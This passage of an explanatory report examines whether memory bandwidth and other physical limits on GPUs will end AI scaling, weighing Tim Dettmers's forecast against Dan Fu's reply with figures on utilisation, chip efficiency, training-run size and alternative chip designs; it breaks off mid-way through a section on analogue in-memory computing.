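Measurements suggest that it often isn't. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed the closely related Llama-3.1-8B on an A100 as it wrote text for one user. With about 2,000 tokens of earlier text, each new token took 19.3 milliseconds, although the chip's bandwidth would have allowed 8.0. With about 16,000 tokens, it took 41.5 milliseconds against a possible 8.9. Part of the extra time is spent starting the many small programs that make up each step. If the extra time in the 2,000-token case doesn't depend on bandwidth, 10 per cent more bandwidth would cut the time per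 token by only about 4 per cent. The 21 milliseconds in the example above is therefore a minimum, and a real system may take much longer.

More bandwidth also has diminishing returns. *LIMINAL* (2025) modelled a system of 128 chips that generate text together and varied the bandwidth of each chip from 4 to 120 terabytes per second. Doubling or quadrupling the bandwidth brought very large gains, but further increases helped less. As Amdahl's law predicts, communication between the chips did not speed up, so waiting for one another took a growing share of their time.

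### Dettmers's forecast

Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher who developed widely used methods for storing models in fewer bits, used limits of this kind to make a forecast in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). He thinks people who expect AGI treat computing as abstract and forget that every calculation happens in a physical place.

In his account, useful computing requires bringing distant information together and then combining it. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed to combine information. But he argues that the resources needed to move it grow with the square of the distance, so memory requires more resources relative to arithmetic as transistors shrink. He cites the caches on a chip as evidence. The larger caches use the same technology as the smallest one but are slower because they are further from the processor. He writes that a chip maker could easily build a chip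 that performs 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, but the operations would be useless because memory could not supply the data for them.

Dettmers applies the same reasoning to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. One part of a transformer processes each token separately, and another, called attention, brings in information from other tokens. He considers this close to the best arrangement physically possible, so he expects little from new model designs.

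He then argues that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018, and that later gains came from features that designers could add only once. He lists them in order:

1. 16-bit numbers, which take up half as much memory as 32-bit ones.
2. Tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once.
3. High-bandwidth memory.
4. Circuits that copy blocks of data without occupying the rest of the processor.
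5. 8-bit numbers.
6. 4-bit numbers.

Dettmers's research compared ways of storing a model's weights in fewer bits, and he believes chip makers have now adopted the best ones. He argues that any further change will save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse. Engineers can still improve how the chips in a rack work together, for example by moving stored conversations between them more efficiently, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. After that, he expects improvements only from better HBM and better chip packaging.

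His forecast combines this with diminishing returns. He accepts that scaling laws hold and that larger models will be better. But steady improvement needs exponentially growing resources, and he argues that exponentially better GPUs used to supply them at a roughly steady cost. Without better GPUs, the cost has to grow exponentially. He concludes that "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" are left, which means scaling would end between late 2026 and late 2027.

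He also rejects the idea that a superintelligent AI could escape these limits by improving itself, because it would need the same exponentially growing resources for each improvement and could do little to speed up the development, testing and manufacture of memory. He compares computers to the human brain, which he believes cannot grow because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support two larger brains. Even if that is true of brains, it does not limit a data centre, whose owner can buy more electricity.

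Dettmers still expects people to use AI everywhere, and he considers the current construction of data centres reasonable, though precarious. He warns that the hardware could become a liability for the companies that own it if research and better software improve models more than scaling does. His conclusion about AGI also depends on his definition, which includes physical work. He thinks robots will have limited effects because data from the physical world is expensive to collect, a reason unrelated to GPUs.

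### Testing the physics

Dettmers claims that the cost of moving data grows with the square of the distance. This is true of the delay in a plain wire. A wire's resistance and capacitance are each proportional to its length, and the delay is proportional to their product, so doubling the length quadruples the delay.

Chip designers avoid this by dividing long wires with repeaters, small circuits that receive a signal and send it on at full strength. If a wire of length L has n equal segments, the total delay is:

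delay = a · L<sup>2</sup>/n + n · t

Here a depends on the wire and t is the delay each repeater adds. If a and t are both 1, a plain wire of length 10 has a delay of 100, and the same wire in ten segments has a delay of 20. At length 20, a plain wire has a delay of 400 and one in 20 segments has a delay of 40. So with the best repeater spacing, delay grows in proportion to distance. But the repeaters take up area and use power.

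The energy needed to send a signal also grows roughly in proportion to distance, because a longer wire has more capacitance. Horowitz's figures fit this well. A cache with four times the capacity covers about four times the area, so its wires are about twice as long. Reading from the 32-kilobyte cache takes exactly twice the energy of reading from the 8-kilobyte one. The 1-megabyte cache has 32 times the capacity of the 32-kilobyte one, so reading from it should take about 5.7 times the energy, and it actually takes 5 times.

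Dettmers is therefore right that larger caches are slower and use more energy, but the penalty is much smaller than he claims. He is also right about the direction of change, because wires become thinner when chip makers shrink them along with transistors. Thinner wires have higher resistance, so signals do not speed up as the transistors do.

Most of the delay in reading from DRAM comes from finding and reading the data inside the memory chip. Distance adds little, since an electrical signal travelling at half the speed of light covers 5 centimetres in about a third of a nanosecond, and a read takes 10 to 100 nanoseconds. How fast a language model writes depends on bandwidth rather than the delay of a single read, because the weights it will need are known in advance and the processor can request them early.

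Li and colleagues give a better geometric argument for a limit on bandwidth. The connections to HBM run along the edge of the processor. A processor with four times the area has room for four times as many arithmetic circuits, but its edge is only twice as long. Shrinking the transistors on a processor of the same size makes room for more circuits without lengthening the edge.

Chip makers have coped so far by sending data faster through each connection and fitting in more connections. According to Ma and Patterson, the bandwidth of one HBM stack grew 16-fold between 2013 and 2026, because the number of connections doubled and each became eight times as fast. The limit also depends on memory sitting beside the processor. Ma and Patterson propose, among other remedies, stacking the two, which would let connections use the whole surface.

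The example of a chip that performs 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second understates another physical limit, power. If the chip used 1,000 watts, each operation could use only 0.0001 picojoules. Horowitz's figure for adding two 16-bit numbers is 0.4 picojoules, or 4,000 times as much. Even if newer circuits and narrower numbers cut that energy a hundredfold, the chip would need 40 kilowatts for arithmetic alone. It would be hard to build, and it would run into both the memory wall and the power limit behind dark silicon.

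Dettmers also writes that memory takes up almost all the area of a modern chip. Gholami and colleagues, by contrast, say that designers of AI chips often removed caches to make room for more arithmetic circuits, and that ordinary processors do better than GPUs on problems limited by bandwidth. They think designers could trade some peak arithmetic speed for a better balance between arithmetic and memory. If so, part of the imbalance comes from what chip makers chose to build.

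### Which gains are used up

Storing numbers in fewer bits is the strongest item on Dettmers's list of one-off features, but this source of improvement is close to exhausted. Each step from 32 bits to 16, 8 and then 4 halves the data a chip has to fetch. In the token example, storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 8 would cut the reading time from 21 to about 10 milliseconds. But only two more halvings are possible before each weight is a single bit, and Gholami and colleagues report that models already become much harder to run accurately below 4 bits.

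HBM fits the list less well because, although chip makers could introduce it only once, they have improved it in every generation since. Arithmetic has also improved without narrower numbers. Epoch AI finds that performance on 16-bit numbers has grown by 36 per cent a year, using data on chips released up to August 2025.

The claim about 2018 is even weaker if performance means arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that operations per second per dollar rose by about 49 per cent a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025. Dettmers could reply that this measure counts operations that memory can't supply with data. The rising price of HBM partly supports that reply, because each unit of memory bandwidth in an AI chip now costs more. But buyers pay for the whole chip, and he gives no figures showing that their costs per token have stopped falling.

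His account of past spending is also doubtful. Epoch AI reports that leading AI chips became 30 per cent more cost-effective each year while the compute used in training grew four- to fivefold. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year and each dollar bought 1.3 times as much, spending on compute had to grow about 3.5-fold a year. Developers' spending was therefore already growing exponentially while GPUs were improving. If the improvement stopped, spending would have to rise 4.5-fold a year to maintain the same growth in compute. Over two years, it would rise about 20-fold rather than 12-fold.

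This makes the end of GPU improvement less of a turning point than Dettmers suggests, but his conclusion about limits could still be right, because spending can't grow 3.5-fold every year for long either. How soon that growth must stop depends on how much investors will pay and how much electricity they can get, and Dettmers estimates neither. His figure of one or two years is a judgement about when engineers will run out of ideas and money, which can't be calculated from the physics of moving data. In a reply to the essay, the computer scientist Dan Fu sees the low utilisation of today's chips as room for improvement.

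## The case that conventional hardware still has room to improve

Fu published his reply, "Yes, AGI Can Happen", within a week of Dettmers's essay in December 2025. He is an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, and an expert in kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. He accepts that hardware has constraints but thinks AI systems are far from reaching them. Together AI, where he leads work on kernels, summarises his argument in *Research POV* (2025). He says training runs for models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often reach only about 20 per cent utilisation, and inference often reaches single digits. He also calls current models a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on older chips and had yet to make full use of clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest chips.

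Together AI sells both computing for AI and software that makes models run faster, so it benefits if customers believe that better software can get several times more work out of a GPU. That is a reason to check Fu's argument, and readers can check much of it with simple arithmetic.

Fu and Dettmers discussed their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*. Each defended his own argument, but both thought that AI's impact comes from its usefulness and how widely people adopt it, and both urged listeners to use AI agents. Fu said that agents could already help write GPU kernels, which he considers some of the hardest programming work, and compared managing agents to managing interns.

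Their main arguments are also compatible. Engineers may have little left to improve in the chip itself while programs use only a fifth of its capacity. But better software can recover the unused capacity only once, so the total gain depends on how much of it is recoverable.

### How software reduces the traffic between memory and processor

Programmers can shorten the time a chip spends waiting for data by using each byte in more calculations. The simplest way is batching, in which a chip serves many users together and reads each weight once for all of them. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, reading the weights took 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one user's token took 0.07. With 300 users, the arithmetic also takes about 21 milliseconds, so the chip can generate 300 tokens in the time it previously took to generate one.

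Batching doesn't give any single user a faster answer. Reiner Pope, who runs a chip start-up, says in an interview transcript (StationLM, *Reiner Pope*) that the delay can't be shorter than the time needed to read all the parameters. Once a batch has more than 300 users, the arithmetic takes longer, which delays everyone's tokens. Providers therefore have to choose between fast replies and cheap ones. In 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis compared chips running DeepSeek V4 by plotting their total output against the speed each user gets.

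Batching also takes memory, because each conversation has its own store of intermediate results. Patel and Singh put this store at 1.3 gigabytes for about 4,000 tokens. At that size, the stores for 300 users come to 390 gigabytes, several times what one H100 can hold, so the provider has to spread the work over at least six chips. The chips spend more than five times as long rereading these stores for each new token as reading the weights, and utilisation is about 15 per cent.

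Adding more users would barely raise utilisation. Each one adds 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic but 0.39 milliseconds of reading, so utilisation stays below about 20 per cent however large the batch is, and below a few per cent at 128,000 tokens per conversation. Fu's single-digit figures for inference are therefore roughly what this hardware should produce when conversations are long, and better programming alone would not raise them to 50 per cent. Developers could change the model so that it stores less, but Pope sees a limit there too. He says that reading only part of the stored results is a big improvement but doesn't solve the problem, and that high-bandwidth memory is "not getting hugely better".

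Programmers can also keep intermediate results on the chip. A transformer's attention step compares every token with every other. For 8,000 tokens, each of the model's many attention heads produces 64 million scores. At 16 bits each, they take up 128 megabytes, which is too much for the chip's fast memory. A simple program writes the scores to main memory, reads them back to rescale them, writes the results and reads them again, so it moves 8 bytes for each score. With heads of a common size, computing and using a score takes about 512 operations, or 64 per byte moved. An H100 needs about 300 per byte at this precision to keep its arithmetic circuits fully busy, so they would be busy only about a fifth of the time.

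FlashAttention, a kernel that Fu helped to develop, works through the text in blocks small enough for the scores to stay on the chip. It keeps running totals to rescale earlier results when a new block changes them. When the scores are needed again in training, it recomputes them instead of storing them, doing more arithmetic to move less data. Kernels like this are hard to write, and programmers often have to rewrite them to get the most from a new generation of chips.

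The third method is to store numbers in fewer bits, which saves time in both reading and arithmetic. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the chip rounds more coarsely and the model may become less accurate. Developers often use fewer bits only in the parts of the model where this does little harm to accuracy. Most of SemiAnalysis's tests used a version of DeepSeek V4 with 8-bit weights for attention and 4-bit weights for its experts. Experts are parts of the model, and each token uses only a few of them.

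### Why utilisation cannot reach 100 per cent

Training should keep chips busy more easily than inference does, because the model processes many tokens at once and can use each weight for all of them. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that chips can still sit idle while data moves. Most of the work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n<sup>3</sup> multiplications and moves 3n<sup>2</sup> numbers, so each number moved supports n/3 multiplications. An H100 can do about 299 8-bit multiplications, each with an addition, in the time it takes to move one byte, which holds one 8-bit number. The matrices therefore need about 900 rows and columns to keep it busy. When developers divide a training run among more chips, each chip gets smaller matrices, which may fall below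 that size.

They can also put different layers of the model on different chips, as on an assembly line. The later chips then have nothing to do until the first pieces of work reach them, and the earlier ones wait for the results to come back. If the line has N stages and the work comes in m pieces, the share of time each chip is idle is:

(N − 1) / (N − 1 + m)

With eight stages, each chip is idle 88 per cent of the time if all the work goes through as one piece, 47 per cent with eight pieces and 18 per cent with 32. But with smaller pieces, each chip has to read its weights more often. A newer schedule almost eliminates the idle time by filling it with calculations that no other chip is waiting for, though it needs about twice the memory.

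Processing more text in each training step would allow larger matrices and more pieces at once. But a larger batch of text mainly gives a more precise estimate of how to adjust the weights, and beyond some point extra precision does little good. In one approximation, the improvement from a single step is:

improvement = maximum / (1 + B/b)

Here b is the batch size and B is the critical batch size. A batch of size B gets half of the maximum improvement, and a batch ten times as large gets 91 per cent. The larger batch takes ten times the arithmetic for 1.8 times the progress. A developer could raise utilisation with larger batches and still waste most of the extra operations.

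Utilisation also depends on which peak rate one divides by. Meta reported 390 trillion operations per second per GPU when training its largest Llama 4 model with 8-bit numbers. That is about 20 per cent of an H100's peak at 8 bits, which matches Fu's figure, but 39 per cent of its peak at 16 bits. For Llama 3, which it trained with 16-bit numbers, Meta had reported 38 to 43 per cent. The chips were therefore doing about as many operations per second as before, even though Meta had switched to a format with twice the theoretical speed. So one can't count both the gain from 8-bit numbers and the gain from restoring utilisation to 40 per cent.

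Training compute has been growing about 4.5-fold a year. Raising utilisation from 20 to 40 per cent would supply between five and six months of that growth, and raising it to an impossible 100 per cent would supply 13 months. Fu is right that Dettmers leaves out this headroom, but including it would postpone the end of scaling by about a year at most.

Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, expects much larger gains. In *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a podcast on the site of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he argues that designing the model, the kernels and the chip together can turn several twofold gains into a hundredfold one. Raising utilisation from 20 to 100 per cent would provide only a factor of five, so the other factor of 20 would have to come from faster chips, fewer bits or models that need fewer operations. Designing a model for one chip can also make it harder to run on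 others. In Patel's example, DeepSeek shaped its model's experts for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation of the H100, and the model runs poorly on Google's TPUs.

Fu's point about lagging models is weaker as a reply to Dettmers. Developers always need time to build clusters and train on them, so the newest chips have usually had little effect on the models people are using. Unless the lag is growing, it delays the benefit of each generation of chips without increasing it. Memory may be an exception for now. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, notes that Nvidia's newer racks give a group of closely connected chips 14 to 20 terabytes of memory, compared with 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes in the older eight-chip servers. Companies may therefore have held back larger models until they had enough new racks to serve all their users.

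### GPU performance since 2018

Comparing chips at the same precision can test Dettmers's claim about 2018 because it removes the effect of using fewer bits. The table uses 16-bit numbers and starts with Nvidia's V100 from 2017, which already had 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory, three of the features on Dettmers's list. The speeds and bandwidths of the first three chips come from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, and the other figures are Nvidia's specifications.

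| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bandwidth in terabytes per second | Power in watts | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 0.9 | 300 | 0.42 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 1.55 | 400 | 0.78 |
| H100 (2022) | 990 | 3.35 | 700 | 1.41 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 8.0 | 1,000 | 2.25 |

The B200, which most buyers received in 2025, is 18 times as fast as the V100 at the same precision. It can also do 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, 72 times the V100's 16-bit rate. That increase is the product of three factors: 5.4 from energy efficiency, 3.3 from using more power and 4 from using fewer bits. Chipmakers can't repeat the gain from using fewer bits, and they can't keep multiplying power use by 3.3. But the gain in energy efficiency is a real improvement, and the features on Dettmers's list mostly don't explain it.

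Performance per dollar has improved too, though by less. V100s sold for roughly $10,000 around 2018. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a price of $30,000 for an H100 in August 2023, and Nvidia's chief executive said in 2024 that a chip of the B200's generation would cost $30,000 to $40,000. At those prices, an H100 did about 2.6 times as many 16-bit operations per dollar as a V100, and a B200 did 4.5 to 6 times as many. The B200's gain equals 24 to 29 per cent a year over about seven years, close to the 30 per cent that Epoch AI found for leading AI chips.

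Dettmers's claim holds up better for memory. An H100 provided only about a quarter more bandwidth per dollar than a V100, so for a program that spends its time reading weights, GPUs had hardly become better value in five years. But the B200 provided 2.2 to 3 times as much bandwidth per dollar as the V100, and Ma and Patterson's figures imply that Nvidia's 2026 generation doubles bandwidth per chip again. With the B200, arithmetic speed also stopped growing faster than bandwidth. The number of operations a chip can do for each byte it reads rose from 139 on the V100 to 296 on the H100, then fell to 281 on the B200.

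Some of the recent gains come from using more silicon. The B200 contains two processor chips in one package, each about 14 per cent faster than an H100 at 16 bits. Nvidia's B300, from 2025, raised 4-bit speed by about half but left 16-bit speed and bandwidth almost unchanged. So the trend Dettmers describes is partly real, but the figures contradict his claim that performance per cost peaked around 2018.

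The longer record of energy efficiency shows an earlier slowdown. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the number of operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, but only every 2.7 years after that. They report the same 2.7-year doubling time for GPUs doing 32-bit arithmetic over roughly the 15 years to 2023. From the V100 to the B200, 16-bit efficiency doubled about every three years. Efficiency has therefore improved about half as fast since 2000 as it did before, but at a fairly steady rate.

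### How far physics allows efficiency to rise

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10<sup>−21</sup>, which is roughly kT without the ln 2, but the ranges in their calculation are wide enough that this makes no difference.) An H100 uses about 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules for each 16-bit operation, about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit.

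That ratio greatly exaggerates how much chips can improve. In *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, a 2014 review in *Nature*, the computer scientist Igor Markov distinguished loose limits from tight ones. A loose limit is so far from what anyone can build that it is little help in predicting which obstacles engineers will meet first. Landauer's minimum is a loose limit, so being 240 million times above it is weak evidence that chips have plenty of room to improve. Markov also described how engineers had got round some limits that once looked firm, so tighter estimates aren't always reliable forecasts either.

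Ho and colleagues tried to find a tighter limit for conventional silicon chips. A transistor that stored a bit with only Landauer's minimum energy would often lose it to random thermal motion, so they assumed that a transistor uses 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>−18</sup> joules each time it switches. They then estimated that even a very simple 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. The low end is based on a multiplier with about 300 transistors, of which a tenth switch at a time. The high end allows for the circuits that control the calculation.

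Each switch also has to charge a wire, and the energy for the wires is:

E = capacitance per metre × average wire length × number of wires × voltage<sup>2</sup>

Voltage matters most because energy use depends on its square. Current chips run at about 0.7 volts. Lowering that to a theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts would reduce the energy almost 400-fold, but a transistor would then pass only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues think the errors would be so common that correcting them would cancel the energy saving, so they used a range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

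They drew values at random from all these ranges many times and got a typical limit of 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit operations per joule. Doubling the number of bits roughly quadruples the number of transistors a multiplier needs, so the limit for 16-bit operations is a sixteenth of that, or 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> per joule. This is about 207 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, chips would reach the limit about 21 years after the H100, in the early 2040s.

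The estimate is very uncertain. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold, which would take roughly 15 or 27 years. The estimate also depends on numerical precision. By Ho and colleagues' rule, an 8-bit operation should take a quarter of the energy of a 16-bit one, but the H100 does only twice as many 8-bit operations per joule. It is therefore about 410-fold from the limit at 8 bits, compared with 207-fold at 16 bits.

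More importantly, the calculation covers only the wires inside the arithmetic circuits and leaves out the energy of fetching data from memory. At the limit, the two operations that use a 4-bit weight would take about 0.0004 picojoules. Reading that weight from high-bandwidth memory currently takes about 12 picojoules, roughly 30,000 times as much. A chip that reached Ho and colleagues' limit would still use nearly all its energy on memory when generating text for one user. Their result is evidence that improvements in arithmetic are not about to end, but Dettmers is mainly concerned with memory.

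Energy also limits how cheap computing can become. An H100 running at full power for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of its price. If chips became free but no more efficient, the cost of an operation would fall only 11-fold. If efficiency also rose 207-fold, the total fall would be about 2,300-fold, excluding buildings and cooling. Any further fall would require cheaper electricity or hardware that avoids one of the calculation's assumptions, such as that circuits lose their stored energy as heat every time they switch.

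The speed of light limits how quickly distant parts of a computer can communicate. At the H100's clock speed of 1.83 billion cycles per second, light travels 16 centimetres in one cycle. The processor is about 3 centimetres across, so light could cross it more than five times in a cycle, though signals in real wires are slower. Light takes about 600 cycles to travel between machines 100 metres apart. Current networks do not reach this limit either. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a message between servers takes about a microsecond, even on a fast network, and light travels 300 metres in that time. Much of the delay inside a data centre therefore comes from switches and software, which engineers can improve.

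### How large a training run can get

Delays matter because some steps in training have to happen one after another. A model cannot start on its second layer before it has the results of the first, and it cannot start on the next batch of text before it has adjusted its weights. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a training run these delays would allow in three months. The model in their calculation has N parameters and 100 blocks of layers, and it learns from 20 tokens of text per parameter, in batches of 4 million tokens:

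1. Each block needs two matrix multiplications when the model makes its predictions and at least two more in sequence when it works out the corrections. At 9 microseconds each, including communication, one training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, which leaves time for about 2.2 billion steps.
3. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can learn from about 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens, which is enough for about 4.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters.
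4. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so the whole run takes about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> operations.

Adding more chips cannot take a training run beyond this latency wall. Halving the delay would double both the parameters and the tokens possible in a run, so the largest possible run would quadruple. Any error in the assumed delay, batch size or number of layers has the same squared effect, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100.

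Problems start well before that. As a run spreads over more chips, each chip does less work between exchanges of data, and eventually the network can't move data fast enough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated many ways of dividing the work and found that, when a run on H100s reaches about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, utilisation drops below 80 per cent of what a single GPU can sustain. A run of that size would need about 6 million H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. They wrote in late 2024 that such a run was about 100 times larger than any so far and about three years away, close to when Dettmers expects scaling to end.

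But developers could still train larger models once bandwidth becomes the bottleneck. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Ten times as many chips would then do 4.6 to 5.6 times as much work, so each useful operation would cost about twice as much. This would come on top of the diminishing returns in the scaling laws.

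Better hardware would postpone the drop. The table shows how large a run can get before the drop begins for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection between chips in the same server.

| Hardware | Operations in the training run |
|---|---|
| H100s on a current network | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| NVLink speeds between all chips | 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
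| Both improvements | 5 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and a tenth of the delays | 9 × 10<sup>31</sup> |

Shorter delays alone raise the threshold 5-fold and faster connections alone raise it 20-fold, but together they raise it 2,500-fold, because either change alone leaves the other bottleneck in place. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this combination perhaps unrealistically optimistic, and in their conclusion they expect better connections to add at most a factor of 100.

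The batch size matters even more. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed, based on a theoretical argument, that the critical batch size grows as about the sixth root of training compute. Researchers at DeepSeek reported that it grows roughly as the cube root, which raises the threshold in the simulation from 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>33</sup>. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this rather optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models were smaller and trained on more text than their own calculation assumes. Still, the limit on training runs depends more on an unsettled question about how models learn than on anything known about chips. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, also says that much larger batches might overcome the limits.

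Shortages of data, power or chips could limit training runs first. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that the text, images and other data available by 2030 would allow runs of between 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> operations. After also accounting for power and chip production, it found that runs of up to 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> could be feasible by then, as The Decoder reported. That is ten times the size at which H100 clusters start to lose efficiency, but within the range that faster connections would allow. Nvidia has already moved in that direction with newer racks that connect 72 GPUs by NVLink, compared with eight in the simulated servers.

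The simulation also covers only training on existing text. In reinforcement learning, a model must write its own answers one token at a time before it can learn from them. At 21 milliseconds per token, a 100,000-token answer takes 35 minutes, so only about 3,800 rounds of training would fit into three months if each had to wait for the one before. Nesov points out that slow answers on old hardware reduce how many training steps a developer can complete, which makes memory bandwidth valuable for training as well as for serving users.

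A run would become unaffordable at current prices long before it reached the latency wall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that 10<sup>30</sup> operations would cost over a trillion dollars at the September 2024 rental price of H100s, about $3.50 an hour. At that price, a run of 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations would cost over $20 billion, and one at the latency wall would cost over $20 trillion.

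## Whether other computer designs would remove the limits

How far data has to travel depends on a computer's layout, so a different layout might ease the limits on moving data. Engineers have proposed designs ranging from a new kind of memory chip to processors that compute with light. In general, the further a design departs from today's machines, the weaker the evidence that it would help.

Ma and Patterson of Google propose some of the smallest changes. They find that memory and the delays between chips are the main limits on how fast a language model writes. Of the trends they list, only diffusion models need more arithmetic, which would be relatively easy to supply. These models generate all their output at once and then refine it.

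### Changing the memory around the processor

One of Ma and Patterson's proposals is high-bandwidth flash, which stacks chips of flash memory (the kind that stores photos in a phone) the way HBM stacks DRAM. They give these rough figures for a single stack.

| | High-bandwidth flash | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 gigabytes | 48 gigabytes |
| Reading speed per second | 1.6 terabytes | 1.6 terabytes |
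| Power | Under 80 watts | 40 watts |
| Delay of a read | Microseconds | 10 to 100 nanoseconds |
| Smallest read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes |

A model with a trillion one-byte weights would fill 21 stacks of HBM4 but only two of flash, so it could run on far fewer chips. However, reading all the weights from two stacks would take 0.3 seconds per token. Flash therefore suits models that use only a small share of their weights for each token. If a model used 3 per cent, reading them would take about 9 milliseconds. Flash also wears out with frequent rewriting, so the system would still need some DRAM to hold a conversation's intermediate results, which grow with every token.

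Ma and Patterson also want to put processors next to the memory, on separate pieces of silicon, which they call processing near memory. They estimate that this provides two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt, compared with five to ten times for processing in memory, which puts the processors on the memory chip itself. They still prefer separate chips for data centres, because processors on a memory chip take up space that could store data, and manufacturing methods designed for memory make them slower and less efficient.

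Processing in memory is also hard to program, because each processor can access only 32 to 64 megabytes of memory. Programmers would have to divide the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example into more than a thousand pieces that rarely depend on each other's results. With processing near memory, three to five pieces would be enough. Ma and Patterson think processing in memory may be practical on phones, which run smaller models for one user.

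Stacking the memory and processor is one way to process data near memory. The connections can then cover the whole surface of the processor, which avoids the shortage of space along its edge. A simpler version puts the processor in the bottom layer of an ordinary HBM stack, which leaves bandwidth unchanged but cuts power by a factor of two to three.

Stacks are harder to cool because they have less surface area. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor at a lower clock speed and voltage. Lowering both by 20 per cent roughly halves the power, and a processor that mostly waits for memory loses little speed.

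Ma and Patterson's remaining proposal is to shorten the delays between chips. If 128 chips share the 70-billion-parameter model, they can read its weights in 0.16 milliseconds instead of 21. But if the model has 80 layers and the chips exchange results twice per layer, at a microsecond each time, the exchanges also take 0.16 milliseconds, so the chips spend half their time waiting. More bandwidth would barely help, because the messages are small. Ma and Patterson instead recommend networks with fewer steps between chips, and switches that combine results on the way. They also suggest that a chip could use an old result when a message is late, if the model's answers remain good enough.

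The measurements so far mostly concern processing in memory. Patel and Singh report that Samsung's version can read data internally at 4.9 terabytes per second, four times as fast as it can send data out. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, a system using this memory produced about 348 tokens per second, 1.6 times as many as an A100. The result covers only the parts of the work that are limited by memory. The A100 produced about 220 tokens per second, but its bandwidth would have allowed about 600 with 16-bit weights, so better software might have erased the difference.

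In a simulation with a 175-billion-parameter model, a design that adds processing in memory to GPUs achieved up to 2.8 times the performance of a conventional system with the same memory capacity.

### Keeping the weights on the chip

The chip company Groq avoided external memory by keeping all of a model's weights in SRAM, the fast memory that caches use. Each chip holds only about 230 megabytes of data but reads it at 80 terabytes per second, 24 times the H100's bandwidth. Patel and Singh report that a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 576 of these chips, which fill nine racks. Together, the chips produce about 300 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times as many as an H100, and use one to three joules per token.

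Whether this saves energy depends on how many users a GPU would serve at once. An H100 running at 700 watts would use about 15 joules per token for one user, even if it read the weights as fast as its bandwidth allows. If 300 users with 4,000-token conversations shared each reading of the weights, the figure would fall to about 0.3 joules per token. Both figures leave out the rest of the server. On-chip memory is therefore attractive to customers who will pay for very fast answers, while GPUs can use less energy to serve many users who can wait.

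Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole wafer, the disc of silicon that manufacturers usually cut into many chips. Its WSE-3 chip has 900,000 small processors, or cores, with 44 gigabytes of SRAM spread among them. Together the cores can read this memory at 21,000 terabytes per second. A wafer always has some defects, so Cerebras includes about 70,000 spare cores and routes data around the faulty ones, according to the blog post *Von Neumann Refuses to Die*.

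The main weakness is capacity, because 44 gigabytes can't hold the 70 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example. According to the blog post, the connection to Cerebras's external memory carries 150 gigabytes per second. At that speed, loading the weights takes almost half a second, compared with 21 milliseconds for an H100 to read them from its own memory. The delay matters less in training, where the chip can use each weight for many tokens. To write one token at a time at full speed, Cerebras would have to split the model among several wafers.

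Customers evidently want the speed. In January 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement worth over $10 billion for Cerebras to supply 750 megawatts of computing capacity through 2028.

### Multiplying inside the memory

Analogue chips avoid fetching weights because the memory itself does the multiplication. Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025) mention this method in *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a review in *Nature*. It works as follows:

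1. Each memory cell stores a weight as a conductance G, a measure of how easily current flows through it.
2. The chip applies each input as a voltage V.
3. By Ohm's law, the current through the cell is V × G, which is the input multiplied by the weight.
4. Cells in the same column share a wire, so their currents add up.

The total current in a column is:

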